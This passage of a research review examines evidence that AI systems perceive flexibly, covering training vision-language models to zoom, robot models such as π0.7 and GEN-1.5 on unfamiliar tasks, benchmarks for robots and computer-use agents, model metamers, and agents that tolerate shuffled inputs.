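Helm and Gurevych also tested whether training with a tool affects performance without it. The versions of Qwen2.5-VL trained with a tool did slightly better without it than the version that had never had one. But for InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma 4 E4B, every version trained with a tool did worse without it than the version trained without one.

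### The failures that remained

Ma and colleagues then examined why the tool did not help more. On 370 questions from three of the benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL failed without the tool both before and after training, and the trained model still failed with the tool available. In 271 of these cases, the trained model never called the tool. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and judged that it should have called the tool in 82.

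They also checked all 99 cases in which the model called the tool. In 52, it cropped the wrong place. In another 37, a person could find the answer in the crop, but the model got it wrong. In the last 10, the crop showed the right place, but the target remained too small or unclear. If the sample is representative, missed calls account for about 60% of the 370 failures, wrong crops for 14% and misread crops for 10%.

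Ma and colleagues tried to reduce missed calls by adding a bonus of 0.1 for a correct answer that included a call, similar to the bonus used for DeepEyes. Qwen2.5-VL then called the tool more often and fixed more failures, but it also got more questions wrong that it would have got right without the tool. The bonus made little difference for Qwen3-VL. A more selective reward might work better, but they did not test one.

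The study covers one tool and two fairly small models, and its failure analysis covers only one of the models. It is therefore good evidence about this way of teaching models to zoom, but it does not show what better teaching could achieve.

### Teaching tool use directly

In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) taught a model to use visual tools before training it to answer questions. Their method, ToolsRL, provides tools for zooming, rotating, flipping, and drawing lines and points. In the first stage of training, they rewarded the model for using the tools correctly. For zooming, they compared the rectangle the model selected with a known rectangle around the target. In the second stage, they rewarded correct answers and let the model decide whether to use the tools.

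The score for a zoom is

2·TP / (2·TP + 0.1·FP + FN),

where TP is the area of the target inside the crop, FP is the area of the crop outside the target, and FN is the area of the target that the crop misses. A crop that contains the whole target and three times as much background scores 2/(2 + 0.3), or 0.87. One that covers exactly half the target and no background scores 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. The formula thus tolerates a loose crop more than one that cuts off part of the target. When Dong and colleagues penalised the extra background as heavily as the missed area, accuracy on VisualProbe, a test of finding small details, fell from 46.3% to 42.9%.

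ToolsRL scored 46.5% on VisualProbe, compared with 41.9% for a version rewarded only for answers. On rotated or flipped documents, it scored 77.3, compared with 62.6. On most of the V-Star and HR-Bench tests, the two versions differed by less than 3 points. Giving both kinds of reward at once was much less effective, because the model often went back to reasoning in text. All of these models had tools, so the comparisons show that the training method matters, but not how much each model depends on its tools.

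Helm and Gurevych found a way to reward good crops without known rectangles. When the model zooms and then answers correctly, their program also makes a second crop of a nearby region. It calculates how probable the text that the model wrote after zooming would be with each crop. If *P* is its probability given the real crop and *P′* its probability given the alternative, the basic reward is

log(2*P* / (*P* + *P′*)).

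This value is zero when the choice of crop doesn't change the probability of the text. If the text is three times as probable with the real crop as with the alternative one, the value is log 1.5, or about 0.41. As training proceeds, the alternative crop overlaps more with the real one, so the model has to locate the target more precisely. The researchers then continued training with a reward only for correct answers.

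The resulting model averaged 77.1% on the four ordinary benchmarks with the tool and 74.0% without it. The gap may be small partly because a model can solve many of the benchmark questions without zooming. Helm and Gurevych therefore made a test in which they could control the size of the target. Each image is a grid of photographs of muffins and chihuahuas, which look alike from a distance. The model has to identify which is in a particular cell, so guessing would be right half the time.

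| Grid | Tool-free | Tool available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 79% | 74% |
| 2 × 2 | 90% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 86% | 94% |
| 8 × 8 | 72% | 87% |
| 16 × 16 | 59% | 78% |

The benefit increased as the cells got smaller, and the tool hurt performance when one photograph filled the image and there was nothing to zoom in on. These results are the best evidence in these studies that a model can learn to gain substantially from zooming. However, the elaborate reward was not essential, since a model trained with a simple bonus like the one for DeepEyes averaged 86.6% with the tool, slightly more than the 85.4% of the model in the table.

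In a harder version of the test, the model has to search the grid for the only muffin and say which cell contains it. On the 16 × 16 grid, the best model found it 34% of the time with the tool and 8% without. Mini-o3 found it only 20% of the time, although it could zoom up to 32 times. Zooming repeatedly helps only if a model keeps track of where it has looked and chooses sensibly where to look next.

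The leading open models have similar scores on the standard benchmarks. All four in the table started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the scores are those reported with tools available.

| Model | V-Star | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 90.1% | 75.1% | 72.6% |
| Mini-o3 | 88.2% | 77.5% | 73.3% |
| ToolsRL | 92.5% | 75.9% | 73.2% |
| Helm and Gurevych's model | 89.0% | 79.1% | 73.0% |

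One question on V-Star is worth about half a point, and the standard error of a score near 90% is about 2 points. The replication of DeepEyes also scored nearly 5 points lower than the original, so these scores are too close to rank the models. The differences are larger on VisualProbe, where Mini-o3 scored 55.1%, ToolsRL 46.5% and DeepEyes 41.6%. Mini-o3 also called its tool most often during training, an average of 5.5 times per question, compared with 3.4 for ToolsRL and 1.0 for DeepEyes.

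### Whether larger models gain more

Helm and Gurevych suggest that models of this size and generation cannot yet search usefully with several zooms, but that larger or later ones may be able to. They did not test any larger models, so this is a conjecture. The high score of o3 is consistent with it, but there is no tool-free score for o3 to show how much the tool added.

Qwen3-VL gained more from the tool than Qwen2.5-VL did, but this comparison doesn't test the effect of size either. Qwen3-VL has only about a billion more parameters, and its developers had already trained it to crop, which is a more likely explanation for the larger gain.

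On some tests, a larger model may need the tool less. Zheng and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 87.9% on V-Star without zooming, only about 2 points below the 7-billion-parameter DeepEyes with zooming. At that accuracy, few errors remain for a tool to fix. A fair test of the effect of size would compare several models from one family, all with the same training in zooming, on targets too small for any of them to recognise in the full picture.

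## Trials of robots and software agents on unfamiliar tasks

A robot that knocks over a cup must then deal with a changed scene, whereas a model that crops the wrong part of a photograph can try again on the same image. Somebody also has to put the cup back before the next trial, so robot tests are slow and small. *X2Real* (2026) adds that laboratories use different robots, rooms and procedures, which makes their results hard to reproduce. Much of the evidence that robots can do unfamiliar things comes from companies testing their own models, and outside tests tend to cover models that are one or two releases old.

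### How images and instructions become movement

Developers usually build a vision-language-action model from a vision-language model, which already links words such as "mug" to the appearance of mugs. They then train it on recordings of robots at work. In many of these, a person steers the robot by remote control (teleoperation) while software records the camera images and joint movements. The model learns to predict the movements from the images and a description of the task.

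The American company Physical Intelligence presented one such model, π0.7, in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe a network of about 5 billion parameters that works in a loop:

1. The model receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, along with frames from the past few seconds and the positions of the joints.
2. Its vision-language part, which started as Google's Gemma 3, combines these with the prompt.
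3. A smaller network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in five rounds into 50 movement commands, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the loop starts again with new images.

All but one type of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so each plan controls the arms for only 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. If a shirt slips, the next plan starts from the shirt's new position.

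A trial can be unfamiliar because the object, the task or the robot's body is new. A new object, such as a bowl of an unusual shape, mostly tests recognition. A task is new if no recording shows a robot pursuing that goal, and it requires the model to combine known movements differently. A body is new if every recording of the task comes from a robot with different arms, and it may require different movements for the same result. Whether something counts as new depends on what the training recordings contain, which nobody knows exactly for collections this large.

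### Training on clumsy recordings

Robot developers often discard recordings of clumsy movements, because a model trained on them learns to move clumsily. Ai and colleagues kept theirs and labelled them. A training prompt can give the task ("peel vegetables"), the current step ("pick up the peeler"), the length of the recording, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. It can also include subgoal images, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later. The labels let the researchers train on failed attempts, recordings of earlier models and first-person videos of people. When they run the robot, they prompt it for quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed close to the fastest in the recordings.

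They tested the labels on laundry folding. They ranked the human operators' recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% and on the whole set, with and without labels. The models trained with labels kept improving as the data grew, even though the average recording got worse. Adding the poorer recordings could make a model trained without labels worse.

In a second comparison, the researchers trained one model without the fifth of the data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random fifth. The model that lost the varied data did much worse on short tasks it had never practised, while the other did about as well as the model trained on all the data. Both had the same amount of data, so the loss of variety caused the difference.

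At run time, a second model generates the subgoal images for π0.7. This model has 14 billion parameters and started as BAGEL, a publicly available image generator. It uses the current camera view and the next instruction to produce an image of the finished step, and π0.7 then moves the arms to match that image. Some of the best results reported for π0.7 therefore depend on both models, and part of the knowledge behind them comes from web images.

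### Folding shirts with another robot's arms

Most of the company's folding recordings come from a small, light robot with two arms. Ai and colleagues tried the same task on a pair of UR5e arms, longer and heavier industrial machines mounted at the sides of the table. They had no recordings of these arms folding laundry. Given subgoal images, π0.7 folded a T-shirt in 80% of trials.

For comparison, they recruited ten teleoperators from the most experienced 2% of their staff, with an average of 375 hours at the controls. All had long experience with the small robot, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each made three attempts without a warm-up. A trial earned one point for each of three folds and up to three more for the quality of the result, and only trials with all six points counted as successes.

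| | Successful trials | Average share of points |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 80% | 85.6% |
| Teleoperators | 80.6% | 90.9% |

The success rates are nearly equal, but the scores in the other column differ. Every success earns full points, so the remaining points must come from failed trials, in which people earned about half the available points and the robot only a little over a quarter. The human sample is only 30 trials, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The reported 80.6% is also not a possible share of 30 trials, so one of the published numbers must be slightly off.

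The operators were also at a disadvantage because they were making their first attempts with a machine that Ai and colleagues describe as hard to control precisely. They would presumably have improved with an afternoon's practice. The study shows that the model handled the change of arms about as well as skilled people did at first, but it provides little evidence of how either would compare with a person folding a shirt by hand.

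The model's training data also included the UR5e pair, but not performing this task. Physical Intelligence's own announcement, *π0.7* (2026), calls the pair one of the rarest robots in that data. Ai and colleagues had recorded it packing a backpack and stacking food containers, for example.

Still, the UR5e needed different movements from the small robot's. On the small robot, people often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the way those arms are mounted. Another test involved putting shirts into a paper bag. The small robot needs one arm to hold the bag open, but π0.7 reached in from above with a single UR5e arm. Ai and colleagues call these strategies emergent. They may be right, although the model could have learned the vertical grip from the UR5e's other tasks and applied it to cloth.

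The previous model, π0.6, also did well when the researchers moved the backpack and container tasks from the UR5e to the small robot. π0.7 did clearly better only where the two robots' bodies required different strategies.

### The air fryer

The company's main example of a new task was loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. When someone simply asked the robot to do this, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer with the left hand".

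The robot earns one point each for opening the fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer. A robot that completes only the first two steps scores 50%, even though it hasn't loaded the potato. Most of the company's charts for long tasks show this kind of partial credit rather than success rates.

Coaching also changes what the test measures. The person decides what to do and in what order, while the model has to understand each instruction, find the handle and produce the movement. This is still difficult, and the company's earlier models mostly could not follow such instructions. But success with coaching is much weaker evidence that the model can work out how to use an unfamiliar appliance than that it can carry out unfamiliar steps.

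The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train another component to issue the instructions. With this component, the robot worked alone and did roughly as well as with a human coach. The training required no new recordings of arm movements, but it meant that the system now had specific training for the air fryer task.

π0.7 could do shorter tasks without coaching. From a single instruction, it could press the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker, wipe a pair of headphones and spin a desk fan. The company had not deliberately recorded any of these tasks. Overall, Ai and colleagues put the success rate at 60% to 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot, and often above 90% on familiar ones.

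### Was the task really new?

Physical Intelligence searched its training data to see where the robot could have learned about air fryers. It found two of its own recordings in which a robot pushes a fryer basket shut, and others in DROID, an open dataset recorded with a different type of arm, the Franka. The company said these looked quite different from what its robot did in the trial.

The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disagreed, based on the video that accompanied the announcement. In the DROID clip, the Franka arm opens the drawer of an air fryer and places a bottle inside. With a sweet potato in place of the bottle, these actions would make up most of the task. The same doubt applies to tests of language models.

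Ai and colleagues had conceded much of this. They accept that the model may be "remixing" what it has seen, because their data cover so many scenes that related skills may appear under another label or within another task. They argue that remixing is what compositional generalisation means, and that a user who wants a potato cooked has no reason to care whether the skill is new or assembled from old parts.

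The reply is a good one for that user, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to predict which other tasks will work. A model that depends on close matches in its data will manage appliances that resemble recorded ones and fail on the rest, whereas the performance of a model that combines parts of less similar recordings should decline more gradually as appliances become less familiar. The experiment with the varied fifth of the data cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because varied recordings supply both more parts to combine and more chances of a close match. Retraining without any air-fryer recordings would be a more direct test, but an expensive one.

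Two of the company's other tests are harder to explain by close matches in the training data, because the data showed the reverse of what the robot was asked to do. In the recordings, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues asked the robot to put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin. They also asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, when all their recordings went from fridge to microwave. Earlier models tended to do what the recordings showed. π0.7 followed the instructions far more often, though it needed the subgoal images to do well on the fridge task. Every movement involved was familiar, so this is a fairly pure case of recombination.

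### Learning from one demonstration

In August 2026 another American company, Generalist AI, reported a robot that learns a task from a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. A person records the demonstration with a pair of hand-held grippers or takes it from a robot's earlier run, and it includes both movements and images. The software places it in the model's 30-second memory, ahead of the live camera images, and the robot starts work. The model's weights do not change. The robot learns from context, as a language model does when it reads one worked question and answers the next in the same way.

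Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports these averages for ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or pulling money out of a wallet:

| What the model received for each task | Change to the weights | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | None | 59% |
| About 50 demonstrations, five minutes in all | Ten training steps | 83% |

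The second row has more data as well as some training, so the 24-point difference between the rows does not measure the effect of training alone. The training took only ten steps, whereas adapting a robot model has often taken tens of thousands. Those steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%. The company concludes that they slightly rearranged knowledge the model already had, and describes the process as reminding the model "of something it nearly knows".

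If that is right, the model mainly uses the demonstration to select which of its skills to apply. A closed jar between two grippers already suggests what to do, so a capable model might sometimes open it without a demonstration. Generalist AI gives no success rate for the ten tasks without a demonstration, or with a demonstration of the wrong task. Either comparison would show how much of the 59% comes from the demonstration.

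The company says it did not train the model to learn from context. It trained the model on random continuous stretches of recorded activity from homes, warehouses and factories, without placing examples before a task or adding an objective to encourage quick learning. The training data never included a jump in time like the one between a demonstration and a live scene. On this account, the capacity is emergent in the sense used here.

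The training data may have taught the model this ability anyway. A person packing boxes repeats the same few movements, and 30 seconds can hold several rounds. A model can then predict the next movement more easily by finding the previous round and continuing in the same way, much as some attention heads in small language models learned to copy from an earlier sequence. Generalist AI offers this as one hypothesis and has not tested it. Training a version on recordings without such repetition would help test it.

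*In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* (Paxton, 2026) reviews several similar results from companies and universities. Paxton is enthusiastic about them, but writes that learning from context does not seem to arise naturally in robot models as it does in language models, and that developers often have to train for it specifically. GEN-1.5 would be an exception, so outside confirmation of how its developer trained it would be useful.

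The company gives no success rates for some of its other, more striking examples. After five minutes of demonstrations of how to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, the robot used a banana as the brush. Given a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl. The company searched nearly 1.9 million scenes for anything similar and found only loosely related ones. But it searched by verbal description, so it could have missed a similar movement under a different label, a problem that Ai and colleagues had raised about their own data.

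GEN-1.5 has had little independent checking. humanoid.guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* notes that the company announced the model without outside validation. Xataka's *Hasta ahora había que entrenar a un robot para cada tarea nueva* reports that WIRED reporters saw the robots work but remarked on their inconsistency, and that the company confirmed that skills learned from context are less robust than trained ones. Their visit makes outright fakery unlikely, but it cannot confirm the 59% figure.

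### Tests with tasks the developers did not choose

A company that picks its own test tasks can unintentionally pick ones that suit its model. Benchmarks avoid this by fixing the tasks for everyone. Zhou, Ye and colleagues presented AGNOSTOS, a simulated benchmark, in *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulation in Cross-task Generalization* at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They fine-tuned existing models on 18 tasks where necessary, then tested them on 23 others, with 75 attempts at each. Thirteen of the test tasks share some objects or movements with the training tasks, and ten share neither.

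| Model | 13 partly familiar tasks | 10 unfamiliar tasks | All 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 16.9% | 9.2% | 13.6% |
| VoxPoser | 18.1% | 12.1% | 15.6% |
| π0 | 21.7% | 12.0% | 17.5% |
| X-ICM, the researchers' own method | 37.6% | 20.3% | 30.1% |

π0 is Physical Intelligence's model of 2024, an ancestor of π0.7. It failed every attempt at seven of the 23 tasks, and OpenVLA failed every attempt at ten. Even the averages flatter them. One of the ten unfamiliar tasks, which involves a USB stick, was easy for most models, and π0 succeeded at it 97% of the time. On the other nine its average was 2.5%.

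X-ICM uses an ordinary language model, which reads 18 demonstrations of other tasks, written as lists of coordinates, and writes a list of movements for the new task. In the simulator, the model receives the true position of every object, so it does not need vision. VoxPoser also received these positions but scored only 15.6%, so accurate positions were not enough by themselves. The choice of demonstrations also mattered, since X-ICM's score dropped to 25.2% when the researchers picked them at random.

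X-ICM also controlled a real arm that had to clear a table in three steps. The arm stacked the cups in 40% of attempts, got the stack onto a plate in 25%, and finished by placing a mango on top in 5%. The success rate fell with each step because errors compound in long tasks, as they do in long sums.

Some of the gap between π0's 17.5% on AGNOSTOS and the 60% to 80% that Ai and colleagues report for π0.7 is surely progress, but even the same model would score differently on the two tests. AGNOSTOS uses a simulated arm that π0 had been trained on only through fine-tuning on 18 tasks, while π0.7 was tested mostly on its developer's own robots, on tasks the developer chose.

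Newer methods do better in simulation, at least in their developers' own tests. *Zero-WAM* (2026), which used a different simulator, reports a score of 46.95% on seven tasks excluded from training, compared with 17.45% and 10.98% for two rival methods. Zero-WAM can take its instructions from a video of a person doing the task. Its rival in the real-robot trials received instructions only in words, so some of Zero-WAM's advantage in those trials may come from fuller instructions.

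Outside tests of Physical Intelligence's models on real robots have covered π0 and π0.5. *Pi0 Experiment in the Wild Poster v1* reports that π0 averaged 42.3% progress on tasks in unfamiliar settings, a score that includes partial credit for unfinished tasks. The testers were impressed that π0 behaved sensibly across many tasks, but puzzled that it failed at some that looked simple.

*APT* (2026) added unfamiliar elements one at a time over 110 trials. π0.5 was reliable with objects it had been trained on for the test. It got markedly worse as the testers introduced new objects, then new containers, then new surroundings, and it sometimes picked up the wrong object. The testers had an interest in the outcome because they were comparing π0.5 with their own method, which did better. The gradual design is still good because it shows where performance begins to decline. *Active Real-World Factor-Based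 Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) surveys other tests of this kind and notes that moving the camera or changing the starting position usually reduces robot models' performance more than changing the lighting or background does.

*RoboArena* (2025) spread evaluation across seven universities that own the same type of robot. Each evaluator chooses any scene and task, runs two models on it and compares them. More than 600 such comparisons produced a ranking of seven models. This method lets many people choose the tasks, but it ranks the models only relative to each other, so the best one could still fail most of the time. The scheme also relies on volunteers. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams did not finish their assigned evaluations, and that the organisers then began marking models with few results.

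Absolute scores can be low. On NVIDIA's RoboLab simulation leaderboard, π0 completed 27 of 420 attempts in one set of tasks and 1 of 220 in another. It ranked twentieth, so many newer models do better. NVIDIA says models rank in nearly the same order on RoboLab as on RoboArena, which suggests that a simulator can at least be used to distinguish better models from worse ones.

The Physical Intelligence models in these outside tests are all older than π0.7. A good next step would be for Physical Intelligence and Generalist AI to let outsiders choose the tasks and count the successes.

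### Operating a computer

A software agent can face unfamiliar tasks without a physical body. It sees a picture of the screen and acts through mouse clicks and key presses, so in principle it can use any program a person can. Trials also take much less time than with robots, because a virtual computer can be reset in seconds.

Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that worked this way in October 2024. *Developing a computer use model* reports that Anthropic trained the model on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly it generalised to others. Like π0.7 on its new tasks, the model was using familiar actions, in this case in unfamiliar programs. Anthropic gave no separate scores for practised and new programs, so the statement remains an observation by the developer.

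On OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs, the model completed 14.9% using only screenshots, while people complete about 72%. Scores then rose quickly. In January 2025 OpenAI reported 38.1% for its Computer-Using Agent, and in September 2025 Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a corrected version of the test.

By then, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach its agent to operate graphical interfaces, and developers had begun to train computer use directly, as they do zooming in on photographs. A high score now shows that the training worked, but not that skill with some programs carries over to others. To show that, developers would have to keep certain programs out of training and report the results for those separately.

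OSWorld 2.0 followed in June 2026. On any test of this kind, an agent can score very differently depending on whether the test gives partial credit or counts only full completion. Suppose an agent is asked to correct four entries in a spreadsheet and save the file, but it makes the corrections without saving. A scheme with one point per step gives it 80%. A scheme that checks the saved file gives it zero, because the user's file is unchanged.

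## Whether the findings amount to flexible perception

Under the working definition, flexible perception requires a system to use its perception for new tasks, stay accurate when conditions change, adjust to altered sensors and seek missing information. These four requirements come from research on how people and animals perceive. A software agent that can fill in a spreadsheet has learned to interpret one kind of scene well enough to act on it, but that alone does not meet the definition.

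### Where the requirements come from

A system can serve new tasks only if it can learn new distinctions. The psychologist Eleanor Gibson spent much of her career studying how people do this. In an experiment she published with her husband James in 1955, people looked at a scribbled coil and then tried to pick it out from a pack of very similar ones. They improved with repetition, although nobody told them which answers were right. Gibson concluded that perceptual learning means coming to detect differences that were in the stimulus all along. This is close to turning available information into usable information.

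A white wall reflects much less light at dusk than at noon, but people still see it as white. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge argues that such perceptual constancies distinguish perception from merely registering a stimulus, as a light meter does when its reading changes with the brightness.

In 1969 the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues found evidence that people can adjust to altered sensors. They connected a television camera to a grid of 400 vibrating points in the back of a chair. Blind people who sat in the chair learned to recognise objects in the camera's picture by feeling the vibrations, and it helped if they controlled the camera themselves. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë offered an explanation in 2001, arguing that seeing consists of knowing how sensory input will change as one moves. An object's image expands as a person approaches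 it, whether the image arrives through the eye or the skin. On this view, a new channel can replace an old one once the person has learned how it responds to movement.

James Gibson emphasised the search for information. He objected to experiments that kept a person's head still and flashed pictures, because animals normally turn, approach things and walk around them to find out what they need to know.

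These authors disagree about what perception is. James Gibson thought that the light reaching a moving observer contains enough information that the brain doesn't need an internal picture of the surroundings. Burge holds that perception consists of internal representations, which can be accurate or inaccurate. O'Regan and Noë also reject the internal picture, but they base perception on a skill. For Burge, an animal with excellent colour constancy that never learned a new distinction would still perceive, though not flexibly. A system that fails one of the requirements may therefore still perceive, depending on the theory.

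Whether a learned system has conscious experience is a separate question. O'Regan and Noë wanted to explain what seeing feels like, but tests of learned systems record only what a system detects and does, so a system might pass them all without experiencing anything.

### Simple pictures that models misread

A system that had learned to see in general should be able to interpret simple drawings. In *Vision Language Models Are Blind* (2024), Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues asked leading models whether two circles overlapped or how many times two lines crossed. The models often got the answers wrong, though they did well on tests that people find much harder. Those models are now obsolete, but later models had the same problem.

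*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 questions of 22 kinds, such as matching an object to its shadow or counting the blocks in a pile. The questions are based on textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development. The researchers discarded pictures that contained a lot of text or required cultural knowledge. Adults answered 94.1% of the questions correctly. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, answered 49.7% correctly, and in a pilot study it was about 20% behind six-year-olds.

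Gemini's results also varied widely between similar tasks. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that Gemini scored 83.3% at following lines through intersections, where most other models scored zero. But Chen and colleagues report that it scored only 13.2% on another line task, Connect the Lines, compared with 89.5% for adults. Each task has only about 18 questions on average, so the individual scores are imprecise, but a 70-point gap is too large to attribute to chance. A general ability to follow lines would presumably have helped with both tasks.

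Newer models score much higher. The table combines the original results with those from two model cards (documents that developers publish with their models) that appeared in summer 2026. One is from Qwen, Alibaba's model group, and the other is *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| BabyVision | Without running code | With running code |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94.1% | |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% | not reported |
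| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | not reported |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| Kimi K3 | not reported | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not reported | 88.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | not reported | 90.5% |

A model that can run code can write programs to enlarge part of a picture, subtract one drawing from another or follow a line pixel by pixel. Running code added 20 points for Qwen3.8-27B but only 6 for Qwen3.7-Plus. The study of crop tools separated the answers that the tool corrected from those it made wrong, but these figures do not. If a program does the tracing, the model and the program together have a wider effective range, but the network may be no better at tracing lines than before.

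The rise from 28.9% to 65.7% without code is more relevant to Eleanor Gibson's requirement. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B have the same number of parameters, so an increase in size can't explain it. Training can evidently teach models many of these distinctions, but it is less clear how general that learning is. Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 extra examples to study the effect of training on such questions, and any developer could do the same. Qwen does not describe its training pictures, so it may have trained its model on similar puzzles.

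New tests are therefore useful. *Kimi K3* reports scores below 60% for all five leading models it lists on PerceptionBench, Moonshot AI's own test of basic visual skills. It gives no human score, so it's hard to tell how bad those results are. Chartography tests whether models can read specialised charts, such as contour maps and candlestick charts. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists scores of 71.6% for Gemini 4 Argon, 71% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Some of the errors could come from a lack of professional knowledge rather than from misreading the chart.

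A text answer can also fail to show some of what a model has extracted from a picture. Chen and colleagues turned 280 of the questions into drawing tasks, in which an image or video generator had to trace the path or circle the difference. They report promising gains on following lines and spotting small differences, but the generators were unreliable overall.

### Constancy and model metamers

Constancy means ignoring differences that don't matter, such as a change in the light, while still responding to those that do. A network can ignore too little, as when moving the camera makes a robot fail, or too much. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested for the second error in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

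An invariance is a change to the input that leaves a network's internal response the same. Suppose one stage of a network passes on only the sum of two pixels. Values of 3 and 5 then produce the same response as 8 and 0, and by the data-processing inequality no later stage can distinguish the two pairs. The pairs are metamers for the summing stage, meaning different inputs that produce the same response there.

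Feather and colleagues made metamers of photographs by recording a network's activity at one stage as it processed each photograph, then adjusting the pixels of random noise until the noise produced nearly the same activity. They kept the resulting image only if the match was far closer than for random pairs of images and the network classified it the same way as the photograph. Nothing else constrained the image, so it could differ from the photograph in any way that did not affect the network's response.

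In each experiment, about 20 people looked at such images and chose one of 16 categories for each. They could usually recognise metamers made from the early stages, which still resembled the original photographs. They recognised those from the last stages at close to the 6% rate expected from guessing, and many of these images looked like static. The networks still classified them the same way as the original photographs. Feather and colleagues found the same pattern in ten standard vision networks, in networks trained without labels and in two networks that recognise spoken words.

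The researchers then showed each network's metamers to the other networks, which mostly failed to recognise them too. The metamers that people found hard to recognise were generally hard for other networks as well. Recognising a dog does not seem to require ignoring these particular differences, since other networks trained to recognise dogs mostly don't ignore them. The invariances are therefore largely specific to one network's design and training. Two networks with equal test scores may have discarded different information, and so may fail on different pictures.

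Training networks on images subtly altered to mislead them made their metamers more recognisable, but people still found metamers from the late stages harder to recognise than natural images. Training networks to rely less on texture didn't help.

These results are strong evidence that the networks did not see as people do. They are weaker evidence about constancy in ordinary use, because cameras almost never produce such images. Across 26 vision networks, how well people recognised a network's metamers did not predict that network's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as silhouettes and line drawings. Passing the test would also prove little, since a network that copied its input would pass. People may have invariances of their own, but the method requires access to a system's internal responses, so nobody can run it on a brain. *Multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration with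 human perceptual feedback* (*MAME*) presents a later method that uses people's judgements to guide the search instead.

### Agents that tolerate shuffled inputs

An ordinary network fails if its inputs are swapped, because it has learned fixed weights for each one. In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha (2021) built agents that could keep working after such a change. They started from sensory substitution, and note that people need months to master difficult cases, such as seeing through a grid of electrodes on the tongue.

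Their agent passes each input through its own small module. An input might be one joint angle or one 6 × 6 patch of a screen. All the modules share the same weights, so none of them specialises in a particular wire. From its input and the agent's previous action, module *i* calculates a key **k**ᵢ, which describes how the input has been behaving, and a value **v**ᵢ, which carries its content. An attention mechanism combines them. Leaving out some scaling and learned weights, each part of its output is

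**m**ⱼ = Σᵢ σ(**q**ⱼ · **k**ᵢ) **v**ᵢ,

where **q**ⱼ is a fixed pattern and σ turns the match between **q**ⱼ and **k**ᵢ into a weight. Shuffling the inputs only changes the order of the terms in the sum. Since 2 + 5 + 1 equals 5 + 1 + 2, the output stays the same, and so does the action.

The agent still has to work out what each input is. In a walking robot, the angles of different joints have similar ranges and change in similar ways, but only one responds directly to a command to bend the left knee. Giving a module the previous action as input lets it detect this relation. The module then identifies a signal by how it changes when the agent moves, which is a small mechanical version of what O'Regan and Noë describe.

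| Average score | Ordinary network | Ordinary network, shuffled | Tang and Ha's agent, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up and balancing a pole | 593 | 38 | 471 |
| Simulated four-legged walker | 2,700 | 232 | 2,576 |

The agents performed somewhat worse than an ordinary network that received its inputs in the normal order, because they needed time to identify their inputs. In the pole task, the agent still scored 461 with five extra inputs of pure noise. Tang and Ha then reshuffled the inputs repeatedly during each attempt.

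| Inputs reshuffled | Pole | Walker | Pong | Car racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 25 steps | 107 | 2,053 | −20 | 732 |
| Every 100 steps | 242 | 2,406 | −10 | 768 |
| Every 500 steps | 407 | 2,548 | 18 | 805 |
| Never during the attempt | 472 | 2,576 | 21 | 801 |

The walker and the car were hardly affected, but in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the agent went from a perfect score to losing nearly every point. Each module relies on how its input has changed recently, and just after a reshuffle that history belongs to a different input. If the reshuffles come too quickly, the agent may never adjust.

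Tang and Ha also tested constancy directly in car racing by replacing the green grass with four other backgrounds. Their agent had trained only on grass, and its average score fell from 801 there to 661, 646 and 503 on three of the backgrounds and 171 on the fourth. An earlier agent scored 901 on grass but below zero on all four replacements.

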